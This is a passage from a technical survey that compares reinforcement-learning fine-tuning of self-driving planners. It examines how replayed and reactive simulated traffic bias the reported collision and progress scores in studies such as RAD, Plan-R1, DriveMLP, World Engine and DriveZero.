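Waymo's planner received vehicle positions as input, whereas Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, trained a camera-based planner. They rendered the views missing from the recordings with 3D Gaussian splatting, which models a street as many small coloured blobs that software can quickly render from new viewpoints. They selected 4,305 clips with dense traffic and a high risk of collision from 2,000 hours of human driving, reconstructed them, and used 3,968 for training and 337 for testing. In both sets, the other road users replay their recorded movements.

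RAD starts from an imitation-trained planner and fine-tunes it with PPO, mixing in one imitation step for every four reinforcement-learning steps. The planner chooses a new action every half second. It receives a penalty for hitting a moving road user or a fixed object, or for deviating too far from the human driver's path or heading. Each of these events ends the run, because the rendered images usually become noisy afterwards.

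The researchers added extra training objectives because penalties were too rare for PPO to learn from efficiently. PPO adjusts the probability of the action the planner tried, while the extra objectives adjust the probabilities of all the slower actions or all the faster ones. They make every slower action more likely if the car hits a road user ahead, and every faster action more likely if a vehicle hits the car from behind, although a real driver behind might have braked.

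| Planner | Collision ratio | Equivalent number of the 337 test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| VADv2, an earlier imitation-trained planner | 0.270 | 91 |
| RAD after imitation only | 0.229 | 77 |
| RAD with PPO but without the extra objectives | 0.249 | 84 |
| RAD with the extra objectives but without PPO | 0.187 | 63 |
| Full RAD | 0.089 | 30 |

RAD's reported threefold reduction in collision rate is relative to VADv2. Comparing RAD with its own imitation-only version better measures what reinforcement learning contributed, and shows 61 per cent fewer collisions. The penalty for hitting moving road users also seems to matter, since removing only that penalty raised the collision ratio to 0.238.

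PPO without the extra objectives did no better than imitation, so reward fine-tuning did not automatically reduce collisions. The size of RAD's gain is also uncertain, because RAD compared mixtures of reinforcement learning and imitation on the same 337 scenes it used for the final comparison. Four reinforcement-learning steps to each imitation step gave 30 collisions, while two to one gave 46 and eight to one gave 42. Choosing the best of several settings on the test scenes tends to overstate the result, though all three mixtures clearly beat imitation.

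It is harder to tell whether RAD drove less. None of its nine metrics measures distance covered, and the penalty for leaving the human's path uses the nearest point on that path, so a car that stopped on the path would not incur it. The imitation steps discourage stopping but don't rule it out. Forward jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 14 per cent higher than with imitation alone, while sideways jerk was lower. Gao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that other road users follow the log and do not react to the car.

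### When the score and collisions both rise

*Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) shows how far the total score and the collision rate can diverge. Tang, Kan and colleagues first trained a network on nuPlan to predict the movements of all road users in half-second steps. They then made two copies, fine-tuning one as the planner with GRPO and freezing the other, which moved the surrounding traffic in response to the planner. The main version of Plan-R1 therefore did not train on log replay. The reward is zero at any step with a collision or a road departure. Otherwise it is a weighted average of time to collision, comfort, speed-limit compliance and progress.

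Zhu and colleagues used Val14, a standard set of nuPlan scenarios, to test the released versions of the planner from before and after fine-tuning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose by 0.034 in replayed traffic and by 0.067 in reactive traffic. The car stayed on the road more often, and its planned paths wobbled less. But peak forward jerk rose by 0.14 metres per second cubed in replayed traffic and by 0.21 in reactive traffic. The comfort subscore barely reflected this increase because it only checks fixed limits. The increase is small compared with the limit of 4.13 in NAVSIM's comfort check, and it concerns smoothness more than safety.

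The developers measured collisions in their own tests, which used a different set of scenarios. All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Version | Score, replayed traffic | Collision avoidance | Progress | Score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 85.61 | 94.83 | 91.64 | 82.81 |
| With standard GRPO | 88.65 | 93.87 | 94.11 | 88.35 |
| With modified GRPO | 91.23 | 97.32 | 91.94 | 90.04 |

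Standard GRPO raised the total score by three points but made collision avoidance worse. The planner improved mainly in progress, speed-limit compliance and staying on the road. Tang and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Nearly 80 per cent of the groups of plans contained no safety violation, so trivial differences between safe plans dominated the training. The modified version, which divides by a fixed constant, improved collision avoidance by 2.5 points over imitation, and the car covered about as much distance as before.

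These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 261 scenes. At that size, standard GRPO's loss would amount to two or three collisions and the modified version's gain to six or seven. Differences that small could change with another training run. But time to collision also improved by five points, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the modified version's gain.

### From replayed to reactive traffic

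nuPlan's reactive mode offers a simple check on gains made in replayed traffic. It uses the same scenarios and rates driving on the same scale, but other vehicles follow IDM and can brake for the car. Planners trained by imitation usually score much lower there. The table shows results on Val14 without rule-based corrections to the learned planners' output.

| Planner | How it was made | Replayed | Reactive | Difference |
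|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.27 | 76.95 | −7.32 |
| PLUTO | Imitation | 88.89 | 78.11 | −10.78 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.87 | 82.80 | −7.07 |
| Flow Planner | Imitation | 90.43 | 83.31 | −7.12 |
| DriveMLP | Reinforcement learning in replayed traffic | 90.38 | 86.51 | −3.87 |
| Plan-R1 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning in reactive traffic | 88.98 | 87.69 | −1.29 |
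| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.84 | 92.12 | −0.72 |
| Recorded human drive | Replay of the human's path | 93.53 | 80.32 | −13.21 |

In the last row, the human's path scores 93.53 among the vehicles that the human met, but 13 points less among IDM vehicles, because a recorded path can't adapt when another car behaves differently. Reactive traffic therefore creates situations that differ substantially from the recordings. PDM-Closed loses less than a point, so the imitation planners' lower scores don't simply mean that reactive traffic is harder for every planner.

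Plan-R1 also reports the most direct test of whether gains from replayed traffic carry over to reactive traffic. Fine-tuning an imitation-trained planner in replayed traffic raised its score in reactive traffic from 82.81 to 87.44. Fine-tuning the same planner in the learned reactive traffic raised it to 90.04, while an imitation-trained network of twice the size reached only 84.94. Fine-tuning in replayed traffic therefore achieved almost two thirds of the gain, although Tang and colleagues conclude that non-reactive simulation "provides limited benefit".

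DriveMLP provides a second case. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, trained a small network of 2.3 million parameters entirely in replayed traffic. The planner learns from scratch, with no imitation stage to fine-tune, so the experiment tests training on log replay but not fine-tuning itself. Its reward at each step depends on how closely the car follows the recorded human:

**r = 0.7 · exp(−δ / (3κ)) + 0.3 · exp(−|v − v_human| / 4)**

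Here δ is the distance between the car and the human's position at the same moment, κ is how far the human moved during that step, and the speeds v and v_human are in metres per second. A tiny constant added to κ prevents division by zero when the human stands still. If the human moved 1 metre and the car is 1 metre away and 2 metres per second too slow, the reward is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.61, or about 0.68. Because κ grows with the human's speed, the same position error reduces the reward less when the human drives fast.

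This reward gives useful feedback even to an untrained planner, since being 3 metres from the human's path earns more than being 6 metres from it. Colliding, leaving the road or deviating very far from the human's speed ends the run with a penalty of −1. The reward also depends on replay, because the human's path is a sensible target only while other road users do what they did when the human drove it.

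On Val14, DriveMLP scored 90.38 in replayed traffic and 86.51 in reactive traffic. The same network scored 53.64 and 32.36 when trained by plain imitation, and 77.19 and 78.05 when trained with a version of Waymo's combined method. The imitation baseline is weak, however. Diffusion Planner, also trained by imitation, scored 89.87 and 82.80, so DriveMLP's lead over a good imitation planner is about half a point in replayed traffic and less than four points in reactive traffic.

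Canevaro and colleagues give no collision figures for the same network trained by imitation, so their results don't show how many collisions their method removed. They do compare DriveMLP with their own run of Diffusion Planner. DriveMLP had the higher collision subscore in both replayed traffic (97.3 against 96.2) and reactive traffic (94.5 against 93.1). On a harder set of scenarios, it led by about four points in both modes. DriveMLP covered less distance than Diffusion Planner in replayed traffic, but on Val14's reactive test it covered more and still had the better collision subscore.

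Gains made on replayed traffic can carry over to rule-based reactive traffic. Plan-R1's replay-trained version and DriveMLP both show this for the total score, and DriveMLP's comparison with Diffusion Planner suggests it for collisions too. Training for both Plan-R1 and DriveMLP included repeated replanning. Gains in single-plan scoring do not always hold up under repeated replanning, according to Zhu and colleagues, who cite World Engine, a 2026 post-training project, as evidence.

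### Why DriveMLP loses less in reactive traffic

When traffic reacts, DriveMLP's score drops about half as much as those of the best imitation planners, even though it trained only on replay. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that imitation planners learn cues that exist only in recordings. For example, a driver waiting behind the recorded car moves up only after the human driving it sets off. A planner that copies the human could learn to set off when the driver behind does. In reactive traffic, the driver behind waits for the planner's car to move, so the cue never comes. The researchers propose that a planner trained on the results of its own driving relies less on such cues and more on its own speed, acceleration and steering.

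This explanation is incomplete because DriveMLP receives the same cues during training. It is rewarded for staying close to the human driver's path, and the replayed traffic reveals where the human went. Reinforcement learning could therefore have made it rely more on those cues.

To test their explanation, the researchers removed information about the car's own motion from the planners' inputs. DriveMLP's score fell from 90.38 to 78.79. The same network trained by imitation improved slightly, from 53.64 to 54.90, and an imitation-trained transformer improved from 54.76 to 61.25. These results support the claim that DriveMLP makes better use of this information. But all the scores come from replayed traffic, so they don't show whether this is why DriveMLP copes better when traffic reacts.

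Practice at recovering from mistakes could explain the result equally well. When the researchers added strong random errors to steering and acceleration, DriveMLP still scored above 82 in reactive traffic, while Diffusion Planner dropped to nearly 40. A planner that has learned to get back on course may also cope better with vehicles in unfamiliar places, whatever cues it uses.

The imitation baseline scored 21 points lower in reactive traffic than in replayed traffic on Val14, but two to three points higher on the two other nuPlan test sets. If dependence on recorded traffic were its main weakness, its score should have dropped on those sets too. Scoring DriveMLP in reactive traffic with and without information about its own motion would test the researchers' explanation more directly.

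## What replayed traffic gets wrong when the car departs from the recording

The argument's second premise, that new plans can be judged correctly against replayed traffic, requires the simulator to show how other road users would respond to those plans. A recording contains only what they did around the human who was driving at the time.

Whatever the planner does, the simulator replays the movements everyone else made around the human driver. The error is the difference between those movements and the ones they would make if the car followed the planner's plan. It is zero when the car drives exactly as the human did, and it tends to grow as the car gets further from the recording, because more people would have had a reason to act differently. But distance alone does not create the error, since a car that falls 20 metres behind its recorded position on an empty road affects no one.

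An imitation-trained planner stays fairly close to the human's recorded trajectory. Reward fine-tuning favours the plans that score highest, however far they are from that trajectory. On NAVSIM, a planner can score higher by driving further than the human did, into positions where the recorded movements of other road users may no longer make sense. nuPlan's score rewards this less, because Karnchanachari and colleagues measure progress against the recorded human's.

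### The car behind

Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second and another vehicle follows 15 metres behind at the same speed. In the recording, the human held that speed, but the planner brakes at 2 metres per second squared, about as hard as a driver stopping for a traffic light. After t seconds the car is t² metres behind its recorded position, so the gap to the replayed follower is 15 − t² metres. The follower hits the car after 3.9 seconds, at a closing speed of nearly 8 metres per second.

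A real driver would brake too. If the driver brakes equally hard but starts one second later, the gap shrinks by only the 10 metres covered during that second, and the vehicle stops with 5 metres to spare. Even a driver who took almost 1.5 seconds to react would avoid the crash.

| Time since the car began braking | Gap to the replayed follower | Gap to a driver who brakes one second later | Error in the follower's position |
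|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 14 m | 14 m | 0 m |
| 2 s | 11 m | 12 m | 1 m |
| 3 s | 6 m | 10 m | 4 m |
| 3.9 s | 0 m (collision) | 8 m | 8 m |
| 6 s | – | 5 m (both stopped) | – |

Such collisions are common in replayed traffic. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four end-to-end planners in reconstructions of 55 recorded street scenes, for up to 12 seconds per run. Each scene was run both with replayed vehicles and with reactive vehicles, which keep to their recorded paths but brake when something blocks the way. With replay, 195 of 656 runs contained a collision that was not the planner's fault. In reactive traffic, only 9 did. Of the 195 collisions, 98 per cent were rear-end collisions and only 6 per cent followed braking harder than 4 metres per second squared, so emergency stops explain few of them. In most cases the car had left its recorded path and a faster vehicle drove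 into the back of it.

If the reward penalises collisions in which a replayed vehicle hits the car from behind, fine-tuning teaches the planner to keep up with the recorded driver and to avoid braking when someone is close behind. RAD does this quite directly by making faster actions more likely whenever the car is hit from behind. This is the wrong correction if the car was slowing for a cyclist whom the recorded driver had passed too closely.

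### Merging, waiting and crossing

Suppose the human driver in the recording edged towards a busy lane to merge, and a driver in that lane slowed down to make room. In the replay, that driver slows at the same moment even if the planner's car has made no move towards the lane. A plan that uses the gap can score far better than one that stands still, so fine-tuning makes the merge more likely, and the planner becomes more assertive than real drivers' behaviour would justify.

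A recording of a more patient human has the opposite effect. If the human waited for the lane to clear, the drivers in it had no reason to make room and stayed close together. Some of them might have let in a car that edged forward, but the replay contains no such response. Every plan that edges in meets a vehicle that does not slow down, so fine-tuning makes these plans less likely and the planner becomes more timid. So whether replay teaches assertiveness or timidity depends partly on what the recorded drivers did.

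*ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for traffic models, includes a similar case. A car on a ramp sets off earlier than it did in the recording, so a vehicle on the main road has to yield. One learned traffic model, CTG, kept that vehicle close to its recorded path, and the vehicle hit the car. Another, TrajTok, slowed the vehicle in time. A model designed to react can make the same error as replay if it relies too heavily on the recording.

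Small changes in timing can matter a great deal with pedestrians. In a recording, the human driver might pass someone standing at the kerb who steps into the road one second later. A more cautious planner reaches the same spot 1.5 seconds after the human did and finds the pedestrian already in the road. On a real street, the pedestrian would have seen a car half a second away and probably stayed on the kerb. In Li and colleagues' sample from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, no pedestrian stepped into the road at any of the 92 moments when a vehicle was less than two seconds away. The replayed pedestrian steps out regardless, so the cautious plan scores 0 and fine-tuning favours getting past quickly.

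If the pedestrian instead waited for the human driver to pass, a planner that stops to let the pedestrian cross will wait for someone who never moves and lose points for progress. Replay gives a better training signal when the human driver stopped and the pedestrian crossed. A planner that drives on hits the pedestrian and scores 0. A real pedestrian might have jumped back, but the planner should have yielded anyway. Making the vehicles reactive does not fix the timing problem, because nuPlan's reactive mode still replays pedestrians. Both halves of the *AETHER* comparison also replayed them.

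### Faults that replay conceals

Replay can also make a bad planner look better. *SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) tested an imitation-trained planner in replayed traffic and in traffic controlled by a neural network that responds to the car. Rear collisions fell from 60 with replay to 2 with the network. Some of the 60 were false alarms, in which the car was driving slightly slower than the human had. Others reflected a real fault, the car's failure to set off at a green light.

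Cases of passiveness, in which the car drove too slowly or not at all, rose from 32 to 124. The disappearance of the rear collisions could explain at most 60 of the 92 extra cases. In individual scenes, the researchers found that the planner would not set off at an intersection while the vehicles around it stood still. Canevaro and colleagues suspect that imitation-trained planners rely on recorded cues in this way, and fine-tuning in the same replay would do little to correct this.

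But the figure of 124 may overstate the fault. Bergamini and colleagues found that their traffic network, which also learned by imitation, has the same weakness, so in some scenes the planner and the traffic may have been waiting for each other.

### Counting only at-fault collisions

NAVSIM and nuPlan deal with rear-end collisions by not penalising the planner for them. nuPlan also ignores any collision in which another road user hits the planner's car while it is standing still.

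The *AETHER* results suggest that this rule removes much of the distortion in collision counts. The planners caused collisions in 113 runs with replay and 139 with reactive traffic, a difference of 4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2 to +10). The paper's abstract states that replay undercounts the collisions a planner causes, but the evidence for this is weak because the interval includes zero. The reactive mode also adds vehicles when fewer than five are moving near the car, which could account for some of the increase.

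Ignoring rear-end collisions can hide dangerous driving, because the car in front is sometimes to blame. Suppose the planner's car brakes at 8 metres per second squared for no reason, with a vehicle 8 metres behind and both travelling at 10 metres per second. A driver who needs one second to react would then have to brake at almost 12 metres per second squared, more than an ordinary car can manage. Under the rule, NAVSIM would ignore the collision and deduct points only for discomfort and lost progress. It would also ignore a rear-end collision caused by the planner's car failing to set off at a green light. The rule stops replay from penalising harmless braking, but it also makes the penalty for dangerous braking too small. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that nuPlan's metrics reward conservative driving.

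The rule does not help with merging, because both benchmarks still count side collisions during a lane change as the car's fault, even though a real driver might well have made room. The rule also does not help the cautious planner in the pedestrian example, because its car hits the pedestrian with its front.

If a simulator doesn't count a collision against the planner, it also needs a rule for what happens next. If the run continues, the replayed vehicle drives through the car. Canevaro and colleagues avoid this when training DriveMLP by ending the run after any collision. Removing this rule lowered the score in replayed traffic by 10.3 points. But the rule comes with a penalty that applies whoever caused the collision, so the planner is again penalized for false rear-end collisions.

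### Short runs and early endings

The error grows over time, so a short run limits it. In the braking example, NAVSIM's four-second run is just long enough for the replayed follower to hit the car. If the car braked half as hard, the collision would come after 5.5 seconds, when the run had already ended. DriveMLP's runs last up to 15 seconds, but its training discounts future rewards by 30 per cent per second, so its effective planning horizon is about 3.3 seconds. A penalty four seconds ahead counts only about a quarter as much as an immediate one.

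Even a four-second run is too long in dense traffic, because a replayed follower 5 metres behind the braking car hits it after 2.2 seconds. Short runs also end before some real consequences occur. A planner might pull into a lane that is about to end and receive its full score before it has to merge back.

Some researchers instead end a run when the car strays too far from the recording. Canevaro and colleagues say their termination conditions mark the region where imitation with replayed traffic remains valid. One condition ends the run if the car's speed differs from the human's by more than 100 per cent while the human drives faster than 1 metre per second. A car going forwards can only meet this condition by driving more than twice as fast as the human. If it stops completely, the difference is exactly 100 per cent, so this condition does not end the run.

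RAD has a similar gap, since its limits on position and heading don't catch a car that brakes while staying on the human's path. In the braking example, neither system would end the run before the replayed follower hit the car. Their limits catch a car that speeds or leaves the path, but other drivers also respond to a car that stays on the path and reaches a point earlier or later than the human did.

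The speed limit still helps DriveMLP. Without it, the score fell by 3.5 points in replayed traffic and by 2.4 in reactive traffic. A tighter limit would catch the braking car, but it would also discourage the planner from braking where the human didn't, which a safety reward should be able to teach. Keeping the car closer to the recording makes the replay more accurate but leaves the planner less room to improve on the human.

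### The case for replay

Replay is hard to improve on when the car stays close to its recorded path, because the other road users move as real people did, including in odd and impatient ways that a formula would leave out. Bergamini and colleagues had the car follow its recorded path exactly and measured how far their traffic-simulation network placed other road users from their true positions. Replay's error in this test is zero by definition, while the network's error averaged 1.3 metres after two seconds and 3 metres after five, even with 1,000 hours of driving as training data.

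In the braking example, replay misplaces the follower by 1 metre after two seconds and 4 metres after three. This suggests that replay can become less accurate than the network after two or three seconds of ordinary braking. The comparison is rough because the network's figure is an average over many road users, some of whom could plausibly have acted differently. Bergamini and colleagues also placed a stationary car in front of a moving one. The network avoided a collision in 97 per cent of scenes, and replay avoided one in none.

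Reactive traffic also introduces errors. IDM keeps larger gaps than the recorded drivers did, so Li and colleagues switch it off between two vehicles that are both close to their recorded positions. They also note that nobody has tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. Chang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation* that vehicles controlled by a neural network can start to drive off the road or move jerkily after a few steps.

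Replay is also used for testing. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) calls reactive road users essential for training but tests with replay, on the grounds that replay is reproducible and that a test in reactive traffic would mix the planner's performance with the accuracy of the traffic model. Replay does make tests repeatable, but it doesn't isolate the planner's performance, because its error depends on how far each planner departs from the recording. Of two equally safe planners, the one whose timing is closer to the recorded driver's will tend to have fewer collisions in replay.

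Errors from replayed traffic may matter little when planners differ widely in quality. The four planners in *AETHER* ranked in the same order with replayed and reactive traffic, although adjacent planners were too close to separate. The errors matter more when researchers compare a planner before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes how far the planner departs from the recording.

Finally, some rewards only make sense with replay, such as DriveMLP's reward for following the human's recorded path. Canevaro and colleagues regard that reward as ill-defined in reactive traffic. If the human set off after three seconds because a gap had opened, the same gap might open later or not at all when the traffic reacts. Anyone who replaces replay with reactive traffic therefore also needs a reward that does not depend on the human's path.

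## Training with traffic that reacts

If replay misjudges plans because other vehicles don't respond to the car, the obvious remedy is to let them respond during training. Testing whether this produces a better planner requires an experiment that changes little besides the traffic. *World Engine* (2026) comes closest. It trained one planner further in six different ways and tested every version on the same 288 scenes. This controlled comparison uses nuPlan recordings, though *World Engine* also applied the method to a Huawei production system and drove it on roads in Shanghai.

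### One planner trained in six ways

The planner receives images from eight cameras and picks its trajectory from a fixed list. It first learned by imitation from about 50,000 scenes. The researchers then ran its plans for those scenes in replayed traffic and collected the 5,340 "rare" scenes in which the car hit something or left the road. Some of these may be false alarms, because replayed traffic doesn't react to the car.

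The researchers used Gaussian splatting to reconstruct the rare scenes so that the planner could drive through them, replanning from rendered images. They also built a learned traffic model that generates the movements of all nearby road users together and takes the car's behaviour into account. It can vary a scene by shifting everyone's destination by up to a metre, or by giving a vehicle close to the car almost the same destination as the car, which forces a conflict such as a cut-in. The researchers kept 31,508 moments from the resulting drives, favouring those in which the planner failed or nearly failed. The reward is almost identical to PDMS, and the objective includes a KL penalty.

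The researchers picked the 288 test scenes from NAVSIM's test set, choosing ones in which baseline planners tend to fail. They tested each version of the planner on these scenes in two ways. The first was the usual single-plan score in replayed traffic. In the second, the planner replanned every half second for four seconds, and a drive succeeded if the car caused no collision and stayed on the road. According to the supplement, IDM controlled the traffic in the second test, so even the planner trained with the learned traffic model was tested in a different kind of traffic.

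| Further training | Single-plan PDMS, ordinary scenes | Single-plan PDMS, rare scenes | Success with replanning | Progress with replanning | PDMS with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.64 | 47.14 | 73.66% | 46.71 | 60.98 |
| Imitation on rare recordings | 87.50 | 52.55 | 74.51% | 47.59 | 61.87 |
| Rewards on ordinary recordings | 87.69 | 49.36 | 69.63% | 51.02 | 60.21 |
| Rewards on rare recordings | 88.51 | 59.20 | 73.35% | 51.86 | 62.78 |
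| Rewards on synthetic replays of rare scenes | 82.61 | 62.69 | 87.20% | 32.49 | 63.22 |
| Rewards on reactive drives, no learned traffic model | 88.53 | 61.88 | 77.96% | 56.74 | 67.33 |
| Rewards on reactive drives, learned traffic model (full system) | 88.95 | 59.83 | 88.89% | 47.66 | 70.12 |

Rewards on ordinary recordings raised the usual single-plan score by two points, but the success rate fell by four. That is about 12 more failures in 288 scenes, and *World Engine* gives no error bars, so chance could explain it. Chance is a less likely explanation for the result with rare recordings, where single-plan PDMS on the 288 test scenes rose by 12 points but the success rate on the same scenes did not improve. A large gain in single-plan PDMS therefore need not reduce failures once the planner has to keep driving. Replay may not be the only cause, because the two tests differ in replanning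 and images as well as traffic.

Of the two versions trained on rare recordings, one learned from the human's trajectory and the other from rewards. The version trained with rewards scored four points higher on progress and one point lower on success. Reward training on recorded scenes mainly taught the planner to drive further, much as ReCogDrive's fine-tuning improved progress more than collision avoidance.

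Training on synthetic replays cut failures from about 76 scenes to 37, but it also lowered progress by 14 points. The planner seems to have learned to avoid failures by hanging back. *World Engine* does not precisely define these replays. The name suggests that they are generated versions of the rare scenes, with other road users following set movements whatever the car does. Hanging back is often the best plan in such scenes, because the others won't make room.

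Training in reactive drives without the learned traffic model gave the most progress of all, with about 63 failures. This version made more progress and had fewer failures than the one trained on rare recordings, but the two differed in more than their traffic. The planner also practised on rendered images and in situations that its own driving had produced, which would probably help in replayed traffic too. *World Engine* calls the traffic in these drives reactive but doesn't name the model. It was probably IDM, the same traffic as in the test, because the simulator's only other options are replay and the learned model.

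Adding the learned traffic model cut failures by 31, to 32. This is the cleanest comparison of traffic models in the table, and the drop is too large for the choice of test scenes to explain, although another training run might have given a different figure. Progress fell by nine points, so the planner may have avoided some failures by driving more cautiously. It is also unclear whether the learned traffic helped because its vehicles respond in more varied ways than IDM vehicles or because some of them deliberately get in the way. If the synthetic replays are what their name suggests, training on them achieved nearly the same success rate without any response from other road users. Practice in difficult situations would then account for most of the avoided failures, and reactive traffic would mainly help the planner stay safe while still making progress.

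The full system had fewer than half as many failures as the planner it started from and made slightly more progress. No version trained only on recordings avoided more than three failures. The starting planner may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers looked for scenes in which baselines fail, and almost any retraining fixes some old failures while creating new ones elsewhere. This disadvantage looks minor, since training on ordinary recordings raised the single-plan score on these scenes by only 2.2 points.

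The gain did not keep growing with more fine-tuning, and several rounds tended to destabilise the planner. The researchers think this is probably because a network of 58 million parameters is too small to learn the corrections without disrupting what it had already learned.

### How a planner can exploit reactive traffic

IDM is a fixed formula, and a planner trained among IDM vehicles can learn what the formula lets it get away with. Suppose the car pulls out at 4 metres per second, 5 metres in front of an IDM vehicle that is travelling at its target speed of 10. With a minimum gap of 1 metre, a following time of 1.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and comfortable braking of 2, the vehicle's desired gap is

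s\* = 1 + 10 · 1.5 + 10 · 6 / (2√2) = 37.2 metres.

The vehicle's acceleration is then 1 − 1 − (37.2/5)², or about −55 metres per second squared. That is more than five times the braking that ordinary tyres can deliver, but the formula doesn't limit braking unless the simulator adds a cap, so the vehicle slows almost instantly and avoids a crash. A human driver who needs one second to react would hit the car after 0.8 seconds, before touching the brake.

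PDMS would hardly penalise this manoeuvre, because there is no collision and the time-to-collision check ignores vehicles behind the car. If pulling out gains distance, reward fine-tuning makes the planner more likely to do it. The studies described here do not report how often fine-tuned planners exploit IDM in this way. A test in IDM traffic could not reveal this exploitation, because the other vehicles would brake just as hard there.

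Learned traffic has no such simple rule to exploit, but it has other weaknesses. *ReactSim-Bench* tests how traffic models cope with a car that departs from the recording. It uses Diffusion Planner to generate alternative drives for the car in nuPlan scenes, and keeps 2,636, each checked by hand, in which other road users have to respond and can reasonably do so. The car speeds up or stops in some drives, and changes lane or takes a different turning in others. The table shows how many road users per scene, on average, hit the car through their own fault within eight seconds.

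| Traffic model | The car takes the alternative drive | The model controls the car as well |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.983 | – |
| CTG | 0.620 | 0.253 |
| VBD | 0.228 | 0.082 |
| MTR | 0.146 | 0.078 |
| SMART | 0.142 | 0.013 |
| TrajTok | 0.141 | 0.010 |

The best models remove about 86 per cent of the collisions that occur with replay, but still have roughly one at-fault collision for every seven scenes. The scenes were chosen to be hard, so the rate in everyday driving would be lower. Even so, attentive human drivers should avoid nearly all of these collisions.

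The second column is closer to how researchers usually evaluate traffic models, and SMART and TrajTok look almost perfect in it. A model that also controls the car doesn't have to predict what the car will do and can coordinate everyone's movements. The task is also easier because the car stays closer to the recording, so the difference between the columns overstates what the models lose by not controlling the car. Even so, a realism score obtained this way is weak evidence of how the traffic will react to a planner that drives differently from the recorded human.

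Some of the learned responses are physically impossible. SMART's vehicles had an acceleration infeasibility rate of 9.7 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for recorded vehicles. A planner could learn to rely on such responses, as it could on IDM's braking. Simulated vehicles that fail to respond distort training in the same way as replayed ones.

The traffic model in *World Engine* has two features that fine-tuning might exploit. It receives the car's planned action as an input, so other vehicles can respond to a manoeuvre before any driver could see it. A planner trained in this traffic has less need to make its intentions visible, for instance by edging towards a lane before merging. The model also pushes two vehicles apart if their outlines overlap while it is generating their movements. If this applies to the planner's car too, some vehicles will slide out of its way when real ones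 would have hit it. The full system also did well in IDM traffic, which has neither feature, so its gain cannot come entirely from behaviour that works only in the learned traffic.

### Keeping some replayed traffic

Some replayed vehicles are worth keeping in training because they do not brake at impossible rates or respond to plans they could not have observed. Replay alone can also improve a planner substantially if there is enough of it. Harmel, Paras and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Is All You Need*, used 6,000 hours of human driving in San Francisco and 2.5 billion simulated steps to train a planner for the robotaxi company Zoox, first by imitation and then with PPO. All other road users followed their recorded tracks. On 10,000 ten-second test runs, the share with a collision or a departure from the route fell from 19.85 per cent after imitation to 0.88 per cent after PPO. Waymo's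 combined planner had failed in 2.81 per cent of runs on a comparable test set.

The improvement is large partly because the planner started out weak. Waymo's planner, trained purely by imitation, had failed in only 3.64 per cent of runs. Harmel and colleagues also evaluated their planner every 20 million steps and kept the version that failed least often on the test runs. Their planner covered 21 per cent more distance than the recorded humans, so it tended to end up ahead of its recorded position. There, the recorded movements of other vehicles are a poor guide to how traffic would behave, and the replayed vehicles behind the car can't reach it. Without a test in reactive traffic, nobody can tell how much of the improvement depends on the car getting ahead.

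Mixing the two kinds of traffic makes it harder to exploit the flaws in either. Suppose that forcing a merge scores 1 in IDM traffic, where the vehicle behind always brakes, and 0 in replayed traffic, where it never does, and that waiting scores 0.7 in both. Training in IDM traffic alone favours forcing the merge. In an equal mixture, forcing it scores 0.5 on average, so training favours waiting. This only works if the reward penalises the collision in replay. If the replayed vehicle hits the car from behind and the reward excludes rear-end collisions, as PDMS does, forcing the merge is not penalised in either kind of traffic.

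*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, a March 2026 study, provides the most direct evidence on mixing replayed and reactive traffic, though it used imitation instead of rewards. Its model learns in simulation to return to the human driver's path after its own errors take it off course. The researchers trained it with replayed traffic, with learned traffic that responds to the car, and with half of each in the same scene. They tested each version in replayed traffic and measured the percentage of six-second nuScenes drives that ended in a collision.

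| Time between plans | Trained with replay | Trained with reactive traffic | Trained with half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.59 | 2.51 | 2.49 |
| 2 s | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2.18 |
| 1 s | 2.24 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 s | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.10 |

The mixture did best or nearly best at every interval, and the researchers call it the most robust choice. At one-second intervals, however, it led purely reactive traffic by only 0.10 points, less than the standard deviation between training runs of about 0.16. Its 0.24-point lead over pure replay is more convincing, especially because the test also used replay, which should have favoured the model trained that way.

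The timing of the collisions is more informative than the totals. Reactive training reduced collisions in the first second by more than 23 per cent compared with replay, but replay training did better in the last two seconds. The researchers suspect that learned vehicles drift or become passive over a six-second run, while replayed vehicles stay as assertive as the recorded drivers. This would explain why mixing the two never does badly, but they did not test the explanation separately.

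*DriveZero* (2026), from Xiaomi EV's driving team, also used an equal mixture, but trained with rewards. Its planner, DriveRL, takes maps and bounding boxes as input and learns from scratch with PPO. The team ran up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once on 96 GPUs. In half of the worlds the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, and in the other half they followed IDM. Pedestrians always followed their recordings. The team also made a few vehicles ahead of the car brake suddenly, at up to 10 metres per second squared, because such stops are rare in the recordings. A second, camera-based planner then learned to imitate DriveRL and scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, slightly above the human drivers' 94.8.

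On Val14, DriveRL scored 95.16 in replayed traffic and 94.25 in reactive traffic, a drop of less than a point. DriveMLP, trained only on replay, dropped almost four. DriveRL's collision subscores of 98.8 and 98.6 were also higher than DriveMLP's 97.3 and 94.5. These results are consistent with a benefit from the mixture, but the two planners differ in much else, including their rewards and the scale of training. *DriveZero* reports no version of DriveRL trained on replay alone or IDM alone. A planner trained in both kinds of traffic would also be expected to score similarly in both, and the results don't show how DriveRL would perform among vehicles that behave unlike either replayed or IDM traffic.

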